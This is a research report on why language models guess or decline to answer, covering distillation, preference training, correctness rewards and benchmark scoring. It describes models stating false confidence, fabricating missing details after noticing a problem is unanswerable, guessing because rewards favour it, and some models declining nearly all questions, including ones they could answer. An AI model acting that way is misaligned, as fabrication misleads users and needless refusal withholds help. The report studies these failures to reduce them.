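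Abstention depends more on whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, with no credit for ties. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, that figure fell from 0.396 to 0.085 after SDFT because confidence was now near 100% for almost every answer. Such a model could not use a confidence threshold to decide when to decline. In most of the other comparisons, though, the figure rose.

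The researchers then kept the training procedure the same but replaced the confidence in the training targets with the student's own success rate over several attempts at the question. In the tool-use case, Qwen3-8B's average confidence dropped from 99.6% to 69.9%, within a point of its accuracy, and it got no worse at the task. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in every setting, though for Olmo on science it was still about 23 points after SDPO. This supports the explanation that the overconfidence came largely from training the student on a better-informed model's confidence.

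In experiments by Hou and colleagues, distillation increased correct abstention. The models answered questions about a passage, some of which the passage didn't answer. Qwen3-1.7B correctly abstained on 55.7% of the unanswerable questions before reverse-KL distillation from Qwen3-4B and on 63.1% afterwards, close to the teacher's 62.3%. Llama 3.2 3B went from 46.2% to 68.7%, with a teacher at 69.5%. Exact-match scores also rose, so the students hadn't started to decline everything.

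These results are consistent with the birthday example. Whether a passage contains an answer doesn't depend on which model reads it, so the teacher's decisions are right for the student too. Copying a good teacher should therefore help, and it did. Forward KL produced more correct abstentions than reverse KL in the Qwen student (69.9%), but about the same number in the Llama student (68.2%).

A teacher's feedback can also favour wrong answers over right ones. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared the reverse-KL loss for right and wrong responses, using 16 student responses to each prompt. For Qwen3-1.7B on SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge, a wrong response had a lower loss than a right one for the same prompt in 60% to 66% of cases across three teachers. The figure was highest with the largest teacher, which had 32 billion parameters. On mathematics,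 the range for the same student was 35% to 39%. On hard factual questions, a teacher's token probabilities may therefore be a poor guide to whether the student has the right answer, which is a separate issue from when the student should decline.

None of these studies ran the most relevant test, which is to count how often a student abstains on factual questions it can and can't answer, before and after distillation from a larger teacher. The student would have to work from memory, with no passage or list of options. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the related problem for AI agents, describes the transfer of calibration to smaller students as "largely untested". Simple arithmetic implies that the teacher's and student's knowledge boundaries differ, but the size of the mismatch in practice is unknown.

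### A distilled model that declines almost everything

MiniCPM5-1B, released in May 2026, shows that a small distilled model does not have to guess. Its developer, OpenBMB, is a Chinese laboratory that grew out of Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. According to the model's description on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenBMB followed pretraining and midtraining with supervised fine-tuning on 400 billion tokens. It then used reinforcement learning to train specialized teachers for mathematics, code, writing, closed-book questions (those a model must answer from memory) and related areas.

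OpenBMB used on-policy distillation to combine these teachers into one model. The student generated responses to the prompts used to train each teacher, and the reverse KL divergence between the student and that teacher replaced the reward for correct answers. To save computation, OpenBMB calculated the divergence only over the tokens to which either model gave the highest probabilities.

The finished MiniCPM5-1B scored −1 on AA-Omniscience without step-by-step reasoning, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). Other models with fewer than two billion parameters scored between −70 and −89. MiniCPM5-1B got its score by declining the vast majority of the questions.

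A user on Hugging Face described the model's hallucination rate as very close to zero. If the rate is about 1%, the formula from the AA-Omniscience results, A = (I + h)/(1 + h), gives an accuracy of roughly zero, and at most about 1% allowing for rounding. A model that declined every question would have scored 0, slightly better than this one.

The other small models knew little too. Qwen3.5 0.8B scored −89 on the index, so it must have answered at least 89 of every 100 questions wrong and at most five or six right. By declining, MiniCPM5-1B lost very few correct answers and avoided many errors. When questions are this hard for a model this small, declining nearly all of them is close to the best policy. The score can't show whether the model would also decline easier questions that it could answer.

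The same user had asked OpenBMB, the model's developer, how such a small model could outrank much larger ones and whether the figure was a mistake. OpenBMB replied that a small model can get a high "non-hallucination" score by often declining to answer, without retrieving the right knowledge, and that people should read the score alongside accuracy and the share of questions answered. For that reason, OpenBMB hadn't advertised the result.

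We can only infer which stage of training made the model so cautious. OpenBMB's previous small model, MiniCPM-V 4.6 1.3B, scored −85 with slightly more parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the change. The closed-book teacher is a plausible source. Its reinforcement learning may have penalized wrong answers more than abstentions, and distillation would then have passed the habit on to the student. But OpenBMB doesn't state how it scored abstentions, and has confirmed that MiniCPM5 has no technical report of its own. The fine-tuning data could equally have taught the model to decline. OpenBMB has published the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning and distillation, and running AA-Omniscience on it would show whether the model was already cautious at that point.

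If the teachers did cause it, the way OpenBMB built them may have helped. The model's description doesn't give their size, but if they started from the same fine-tuned model as the student, which is also an inference, they would have known nearly the same facts. In the worked example, T would be close to S, so the teacher's choices of when to answer would suit the student. A much larger general-purpose teacher would not match the student's knowledge this closely.

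A larger successor provides better evidence that the caution is selective. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5 2B* describes using the same recipe on a bigger scale to distill 16 specialized models into one of about 2.5 billion parameters. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the model attempted 29% of the AA-Omniscience questions and got 8% of all questions right, for a hallucination rate of 22% and an index of −12. About 28% of its attempts were therefore correct. Qwen3.5 9B, almost four times its size, got 16% of all questions right, but its index of −53 implies about 69 wrong answers per 100 questions, so only about 19% of its attempts were correct.

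MiniCPM5-2B probably tended to decline questions it would have got wrong. If it had declined questions at random, its expected success rate on them would have been 28%, the same as on the questions it answered. It would then have had far more factual knowledge than Qwen3.5 9B, which is hard to believe of a much smaller model. Even so, it gave wrong answers to about 20 questions in every 100, so its threshold for answering was still too low for its attempts to improve its score on the index.

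## Human preference training and the loss of calibration

After supervised fine-tuning, most developers train models on human preferences. This can make a model overconfident, because raters tend to prefer responses that sound complete and confident. But a model can lose calibration without losing its ability to abstain. If its confidence has risen on every question, it may still be less confident on the questions it is more likely to get wrong. Raising the confidence threshold for answering would then make it abstain on those questions again.

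### How a modest preference becomes near-certainty

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, give the quantity that RLHF maximizes as

E[r(x, y)] − β D(π‖π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is a response the model writes, and r is the reward model's score for y. The model in training is π, and π_ref is the same model before this stage. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section, and β sets its weight.

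The first term narrows the spread of probabilities. On its own, it would be highest if the model always wrote the top-scoring response, even one that scored only slightly better than the next. The second term pulls the model back towards its earlier probabilities, so it preserves whatever spread was already there. The best compromise is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Training therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by e raised to the power of their score gap divided by β.

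Suppose a model is equally likely to answer a question or say "I don't know", and 70% of raters prefer the answer. A reward model learns its scores by minimizing −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), so the score gap that best fits these raters is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With β at 1, the trained model would answer 70% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds of answering would grow about 4,800-fold, and the model would almost never abstain. It would favor the preferred response more strongly than people do, a pattern Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. Training approaches these results as a limit, and a developer can stop well before reaching it.

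DPO, the shortcut that many open recipes use, has the same optimum. It minimizes

−log σ(β log [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)]),

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. If each pair has only one verdict, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the formula provides no natural stopping point. In both methods, the truth of a response matters only if it affects the ratings.

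### Why assured answers score higher

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined datasets used for RLHF and found that the human raters were biased against uncertain language. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar bias in reward models. The researchers took pairs of better and worse responses and added a line to each stating a confidence from 0 to 10. When shown two copies of the same response, the reward models consistently preferred the one with a confidence of 7 or more to the one with 3 or less, even when the response was bad. When the worse response in a pair had the high number and the better one had the low number, the reward models preferred the worse one much more often than they had without the numbers.

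The bias persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. A good reward model should score a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong answer, but all five preferred the direct one. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

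Fein and colleagues then identified the direction in each reward model's activations that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it. After this change, the reward models scored direct answers higher than hedged ones on questions where they could distinguish correct from incorrect answers, and scored hedged answers higher on the other questions. Their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The reward models already had information about correctness, but a general preference for confident answers had masked it.

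A hedged answer still contains an answer, so these tests don't show how the same reward models would score a plain "I don't know".

### Measuring the damage

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

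ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. Model A from the first section got four of five questions right at 80% confidence and one of five at 20%, so its ECE is 0. Now suppose preference training leaves its answers unchanged but multiplies the odds behind each confidence by 12. The 80% becomes 98% and the 20% becomes 75%, so

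ECE = 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.98| + 0.5 × |0.20 − 0.75| = 0.365.

Under a rule to decline any question below 50% confidence, the model used to decline the five doubtful questions and now declines none. But the AUROC is still 0.80, and raising the threshold to 90% would restore exactly the old behavior.

The best-known example of this damage is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plots the probability the model gave each option in multiple-choice questions against how often that option was right. The points lay close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration before post-training, but clearly departed from it afterwards. The plots cover only probabilities on listed options, so they don't show how often GPT-4 abstained when writing freely. They also compare only the pretrained model with the finished one, so they can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the fine-tuning before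 it.

Developers have since largely stopped publishing such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports for nine later models or model families, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results.

Outside researchers can run the test on open-weight models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on multiple-choice questions. They ran each post-trained model with and without its chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's.

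| ECE | Base model | Post-trained, no chat template | Post-trained, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. Most of the calibration error came from the training, though the chat template usually added a little.

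Preference training may not be the main cause, because these models had also been through supervised fine-tuning. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) tested the stages separately and found that instruction fine-tuning significantly damaged calibration, while subsequent RLHF did little further damage, even when it ran for longer.

### More confidence in its own answers

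Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question with one of its four options given as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. In one version the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, and in the other it appeared in the user's message.

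All six models were more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence from token probabilities, 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2, a closed model, showed the same bias, with differences of 8 to 22 points. The bias also appeared on mathematics problems and on factual questions without listed options.

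Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the confidence measure, the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. A tendency to agree with the user would have made the total higher for the user's options.

This bias matters most for a model that answers first and then checks itself, because the check will be too lenient. Moving the answer into a user message makes the check stricter without retraining. The bias can't explain why a model starts to answer instead of abstaining, since at that point it hasn't produced an answer to check.

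### Restoring calibration

The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind a model's probabilities by a constant. A constant above 1 makes the probabilities more even. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) describes a preset temperature, which Kadavath and colleagues used in 2022, as an effective way to reduce such miscalibration.

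Xiao and colleagues compared this with a method they call calibration-aware fine-tuning. They trained models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, applying the loss only to the letter of the correct answer. Preference collapse, they argue, makes a model put nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right, and a little training on correct answers reduces its confidence in the wrong ones. Three of their models had been through DPO:

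| | ECE after DPO | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE after calibration-aware fine-tuning | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3%, 64.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1%, 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3%, 65.1% |

Temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error, and fine-tuning removed more. On science questions from a dataset not used in training, OLMo 2's error fell from 0.133 to 0.116 with temperature scaling and to 0.023 with fine-tuning. For Tülu 3, the two methods did equally well on that dataset.

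A fourth model, Vicuna 7B, had an ECE of 0.142 before any repair. Xiao and colleagues list it as an RLHF model, but they describe it only as fine-tuned on conversations shared by users. It is therefore better evidence that a model can become overconfident without preference training.

Calibration and accuracy can also conflict. Xiao and colleagues define a threshold as the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model could reach. Below it, a model can in principle become calibrated without losing accuracy, and they place most preference-trained models there. When they also trained on the text of the questions, accuracy on similar questions rose to about 83–85% for the three DPO models, but the ECE was higher than after the simpler fine-tuning, and they had to add a separate penalty for miscalibration to control it. When they trained Tülu 3 on that penalty alone, its ECE fell to 0.0002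 and its accuracy to 25%. It was guessing among four options with about 25% confidence, so it was calibrated, but its confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Does the ranking survive?

Reliable abstention requires that preference training keep the model more confident on questions it can answer than on those it can't. Under the RLHF formula, training changes the log-odds of answering over abstaining on each question by adding the reward gap between the two, divided by β. If raters favor answers by the same amount on every question, the log-odds all rise equally, so the order of the questions stays the same and only the threshold for answering needs to change.

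If raters favor answers over "I don't know" more on some questions than on others, for reasons unrelated to what the model knows, the order in which the model's confidence ranks those questions changes, and no threshold can restore it. For example, confident medical advice may impress raters more than confident answers about geography. Raters who spot wrong answers and mark them down could even improve the order, by making the model less inclined to answer when it doesn't know.

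Rescaling can't repair a damaged ranking. In a test of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) found that a higher temperature reduced one Gemma model's ECE but left its AUROC almost unchanged. So if rescaling makes a model useful for abstention, its ranking must already have been useful. The proper way to test whether preference training damaged the ranking is to compare the AUROC before and after that training. A low ECE after rescaling isn't enough, because the model guessing at 25% confidence also has a low ECE but no useful ranking.

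In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) measured the calibration of Qwen3 4B on seven tasks. They trained copies of the model on the same data with different methods, including SFT and DPO.

| Average over seven tasks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

DPO reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) but slightly weakened discrimination. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to accuracy rising closer to the model's confidence, which stayed too high.

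The small fall in AUROC came almost entirely from school mathematics, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The average across the other six tasks stayed at 0.81. On trivia questions the model had to answer from memory, the closest of the seven tasks to AA-Omniscience, AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.851. In this experiment, DPO didn't damage the part of the signal that matters most for factual abstention. This result is limited because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and the preference data came from benchmark tasks, not from people's choices between chatbot replies.

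Leng and colleagues used ordinary RLHF, with a reward model trained on preferences, and asked models to state their confidence. They conclude that RLHF worsened both ECE and AUROC, but their results for Llama 3 8B are mixed. Across six datasets and two prompt styles, ECE fell in nine of 12 comparisons, while AUROC rose in six and fell in six. For Mistral 7B, most changes in ECE were small increases. Even before RLHF, the AUROC of stated confidence was only about 0.5 to 0.65, so there was little discrimination to lose.

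Even when a model's confidence still ranks its answers well, it can be hard to use. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3 4B answer trivia questions and look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, a decision much like abstaining. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased lookups only from 25% to 31% of questions, because most confidences were close to 0 or 100%. After SFT, the same change raised lookups from 2% to 84%. To make the original model more cautious, a developer would have to set the threshold very close to 100%.

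### Open models and preferences written by AI

Many open recipes replace human raters with a stronger model, which is cheaper but may introduce its own bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) had five models mark answers as right or wrong against a reference answer. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to some answers without changing their content. All five judges, including GPT-4o, were biased against such phrases. Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of one set of correct answers when they were stated plainly but only 48% when they were hedged. The bias was much weaker in Llama 3 70B, whose acceptance rate fell from 95% to 92%.

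Human judges in the same study weren't affected by the phrases, but they were judging correctness. The raters in *Relying on the Unreliable* were choosing the response they preferred, and they did penalize uncertainty. Replacing AI ratings with human ones may therefore not remove the bias.

At least one open model trained this way shows the expected effect. Tülu 2 7B was trained with DPO on a public dataset of preferences based on GPT-4's ratings. Leng and colleagues found that it mostly stated confidence near the top of the scale, while the version before DPO used a wider range. A DPO model can also serve as a reward model, because the change in a response's probability during training works as a score. Used this way, Tülu 2 scored the same response higher when it came with a statement of high confidence.

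OLMo 2 7B, whose recipe also includes DPO, is badly overconfident too. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) tested the finished model on question answering. The model got 16% of the questions right with an ECE of 0.79, which implies an average stated confidence of about 95%. Its AUROC was 0.55, barely better than chance. The result can't be attributed to DPO, because the model had also been trained by reinforcement learning with correctness rewards and the paper didn't test earlier checkpoints.

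A model that is overconfident in this way doesn't always abstain less. Becker and colleagues found that Olmo 3 7B declined far more biographies after preference training than before. DPO raises the probability of the preferred responses in its training data, and in Olmo 3's data those may have included abstentions more often than the rejected responses did. A developer could therefore use DPO to train a model to abstain either more or less.

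These studies don't isolate the effect of AI-generated preferences on abstention. Researchers could do so by training two copies of one SFT checkpoint with DPO on the same response pairs, using human preferences for one and a model's for the other, and then counting how often each copy declines factual questions it can and can't answer.

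## Rewards for correct answers and the incentive to guess

In open recipes such as Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, reinforcement learning with correctness rewards comes after preference training. In the simplest scheme, "I don't know" earns the same reward as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise an unsure model's reward but can't lower it. Developers can change this by penalizing wrong answers, but whether this works depends on the size of the penalty and how often the model already abstains.

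### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is

p − (1 − p)L.

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when

p > L / (1 + L).

The threshold is 50% with L = 1 (as in the AA-Omniscience index), 75% with L = 3, and 90% with L = 9. With L = 0 the threshold is zero, so any answer with some chance of being right beats abstaining. If a model names one of 365 dates for a birthday it never learned, its expected reward is 1/365, which is still more than the zero it would get for abstaining. Better calibration wouldn't help, because even a model that estimated its chance of success exactly would get a higher expected reward by guessing.

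Training doesn't use expected rewards directly. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several responses to the same question. Training makes a response more probable if its reward is above the group's average and less probable if it is below. Take a group of eight responses, with two right, five wrong and one abstention:

| | Reward, L = 0 | Reward minus group mean (0.25) | Reward, L = 1 | Reward minus group mean (−0.375) |
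|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each right answer | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.375 |
| Each wrong answer | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.625 |
| The abstention | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.375 |

With no penalty, training discourages the abstention exactly as much as a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, it reinforces the abstention. (Many versions of GRPO also divide by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of these numbers but not their signs.)

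In general, if a group has c right answers and i wrong ones, training reinforces abstention when c − L × i is below zero, which is the same as

c / (c + i) < L / (1 + L).

This is the earlier threshold, with the model's success rate on the question in place of p. The reward therefore adapts as the model's abilities change, whereas the "I don't know" labels used in fine-tuning go out of date. With L = 0, the condition never holds. One right answer in the group then makes the model less likely to abstain, and if there are no right answers, all eight rewards are zero and the model doesn't change.

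A penalty can't reinforce abstention if no response in the group abstains. With two right answers and six wrong ones, for example, training under L = 1 reinforces only the right answers. A model that abstains on 1% of its attempts will produce at least one abstention in only about 8% of groups of eight. The penalty therefore works much faster on a model that has already learned to abstain sometimes. If all eight responses abstain, they all earn zero, and training on that question can't reveal that the model is able to answer it.

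### Changing only the reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of reward using the same method. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on that set and three others. The two-level reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. After GRPO subtracts the average, this treats abstention just as L = 0 does. The three-level reward gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so L was 1. The table shows averages over the four test sets when the models answered from memory. It also includes R-Tuning, the supervised method that uses "I don't know" as the label for questions a model doesn't know the answer to.

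| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama, two-level reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama, three-level reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Llama, R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Qwen, before training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen, two-level reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen, three-level reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen, R-Tuning | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |

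With the two-level reward, both models gave a few more right answers and almost stopped abstaining, as expected from the arithmetic. With the three-level reward, Llama gave about one fewer right answer per 100 questions and more than 30 fewer wrong ones. After R-Tuning, Llama declined nearly as often but gave far fewer right answers, so it was better at choosing which questions to decline when trained with the three-level reward.

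Wei and colleagues also tracked abstention during training. Under the three-level reward, abstention rose in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in groups that also contained a right answer. They say the reward penalizes abstention in the second kind of group, but the group of eight above has two right answers and still reinforces it. Abstention may have fallen in those groups because training reinforced right answers more strongly than abstention.

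The reward for abstaining works like a dial. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining a, answering pays above a confidence of (1 + a)/2. The researchers tried three values of a with Llama on CRAG, this time giving the model retrieved documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
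| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% removed 7.5 wrong answers and about one right answer per 100 questions. Raising it to 75% removed only 3.6 more wrong answers, along with six more right ones. Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward for abstaining, but in their score each wrong answer cancels one right answer. If a wrong answer canceled three right ones, the model with the 0.5 reward would score higher, at 3.1 against −1.6.

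Wei and colleagues also tried a bonus for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Adding it to the three-level reward lowered the average score from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the fixed list of failed questions, which became outdated as the model learned during training.

The main failure of the three-level reward is too much caution on hard questions. After training with it, Qwen declined 91% of MuSiQue's multi-step reasoning questions when given no documents. Declining most of them was sensible, since it had answered only 7.9% correctly before training, but afterwards it answered just 3.6% correctly. Only about 40% of its remaining attempts were right, so it still lost points by answering. A model could in principle learn to decline almost everything, and OpenBMB hasn't disclosed whether a penalty of this kind had that effect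 on MiniCPM5-1B. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, R-Tuning came closest to causing this on questions the model could answer. A model that had solved 83% of a set of school mathematics problems declined 91% of them after R-Tuning, while the model trained with the three-level reward declined 2.7% and solved 85%.

### Benchmarks that pay for guesses

The arithmetic for L = 0 applies to tests as well as training. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a test gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, under instructions that may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up details. On most of these tests, a model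 that never hallucinated and always admitted uncertainty would score lower than an otherwise identical model that guessed when unsure.

Benchmarks don't change a model's parameters, and Kalai and colleagues accept in a summary of their work on OpenAI's website that benchmarks don't directly cause hallucinations. They argue that developers choose training methods and final models that do well on leaderboards, which mostly rank by accuracy. No experiment has tested this argument about developers' behavior. It also leaves much unexplained. Developers who competed on the same benchmarks in the spring of 2026 released models with widely different hallucination rates, so the pressure to guess can't have determined their choices.

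The same summary shows how little accuracy can reveal. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, o4-mini scores two points higher than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. For every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more and gave 49 more wrong answers. Deducting 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead, and deducting a full point would give it a score of −4, compared with −51 for o4-mini. The models differ in more than their willingness to guess, and OpenAI doesn't explain what made the newer one more cautious. The comparison is therefore evidence of how scoring affects rankings, but not of how a particular reward affects a model's behavior.

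Kalai and colleagues propose that each benchmark question state the penalty for a wrong answer. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. This penalty is the threshold formula from above, solved for L. A level of 50% means a penalty of 1, and 90% means a penalty of 9. (For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Some exams for people already work this way, including entrance exams for India's engineering colleges, and the American SAT did in earlier years.

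Stating the penalty for wrong answers matters because no single level of caution is best for all penalties. If the question doesn't include the penalty, a model that guesses often will score better when the penalty is small and one that abstains often will score better when it is large, and developers will disagree about which test is fair. If the question does include it, one model can do best at every penalty level by changing when it abstains, which Kalai and colleagues call "behavioral calibration". A tester can check for this by asking the same questions at several penalty levels and comparing the error rates, without asking the model to state its confidence. Kalai and colleagues want stated penalties added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software, because they expect a separate hallucination test to have little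 influence.

The proposal assumes that a model can follow the stated level. Whether Gemma 3 27B could do so depended on the wording, so a low score could reflect a poor grasp of the instruction as well as a poor estimate of its own limits.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

If rewarding correct answers encourages guessing, models trained to reason with those rewards should abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench partly to test this. They started with a shortlist of 82 datasets and assembled more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain. Some have no known answer or depend on opinion. Others contain a false premise, ask about facts that may have changed since training, omit a necessary detail or leave the user's intent unclear. For three sets of mathematics and science questions, the researchers made unanswerable versions by deleting everything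 before the final question, such as the facts in a word problem.

The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each response as abstaining or not, and it matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Larger models did not always do better, and Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average abstention rate.

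Kirichenko and colleagues compared two open reasoning models with the models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects such models are trained for, although their accuracy on questions with answers had improved. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, up to about 4,000 tokens, its accuracy rose again, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's closed o1 model were mixed.

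Neither comparison tests correctness rewards directly. DeepSeek made its smaller model by fine-tuning Llama on responses from R1, and s1.1 is a version of Qwen fine-tuned on a small set of reasoning examples. Both models learned to reason by imitating a teacher, and both abstained less than the models they started from, so the results are at least as relevant to distillation as to rewards. Correctness rewards may have led the teacher to abstain less, but these comparisons can't show that.

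Kirichenko and colleagues ran a more direct test on the open checkpoints of Tülu 3, measuring abstention after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training with DPO, and after reinforcement learning with correctness rewards. The first two stages increased abstention on most kinds of question, but fine-tuning sharply reduced it on questions that left out a necessary detail, possibly because the training data contained few such questions. Reinforcement learning then lowered abstention overall, and the 70-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern.

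That stage used mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check. Almost all such tasks have a solution, so a model may rarely abstain on them. Under the group arithmetic, the reward can't discourage a response the model never gives. The drop on AbstentionBench may therefore be a side effect of learning to always produce a final answer. Side effects can vary between recipes, and in the biography test described earlier, Olmo 3 7B declined to answer slightly more often after reinforcement learning than before.

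### Recognizing the problem and answering anyway

Kirichenko and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on an unanswerable question and then gave a definite answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied this behavior in five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used math problems made unanswerable, for example by deleting key information. They prompted the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

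Three of the models were distilled from DeepSeek R1, and they abstained on 17%, 21% and 37% of the problems. The other two, Qwen3 8B and 14B, abstained on 47% and 54%. When the models failed to abstain, they either invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge that wasn't in the question, or kept reconsidering the problem until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. On one problem that used the symbol ⊗ for an operation without defining it, a model repeatedly noted the missing definition and then tried another interpretation.

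To find out what the models had recognized, Liu and colleagues interrupted their reasoning at various points, often after the word "wait", and made them answer at once. In more than half of the cases where a model had gone in circles, interrupting it could produce a correct "I don't know". The models could also often explain correctly why a problem had no answer, but this is weaker evidence because the request for an explanation revealed that there was no answer.

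A test of the models' activations avoids this weakness. Liu and colleagues used 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems to train simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a problem was answerable. The classifiers became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end most were right more than 80% of the time. The researchers then used such a classifier to monitor the reasoning, and steered the model towards abstaining when the classifier detected an unanswerable problem. The smallest Llama model's abstention rate rose from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 62% to 61%.

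These models had a signal that a problem was unanswerable, but that signal was only weakly linked to abstaining. Liu and colleagues didn't test the models as they were before reasoning training, so the link may already have been weak then. The result also may not apply to facts a model never learned.

### Paying for honest confidence

Another remedy is to reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model give an answer and then a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. The reward is

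z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong answer with 90% confidence costs 0.81, and a wrong answer with 10% confidence costs only 0.01.

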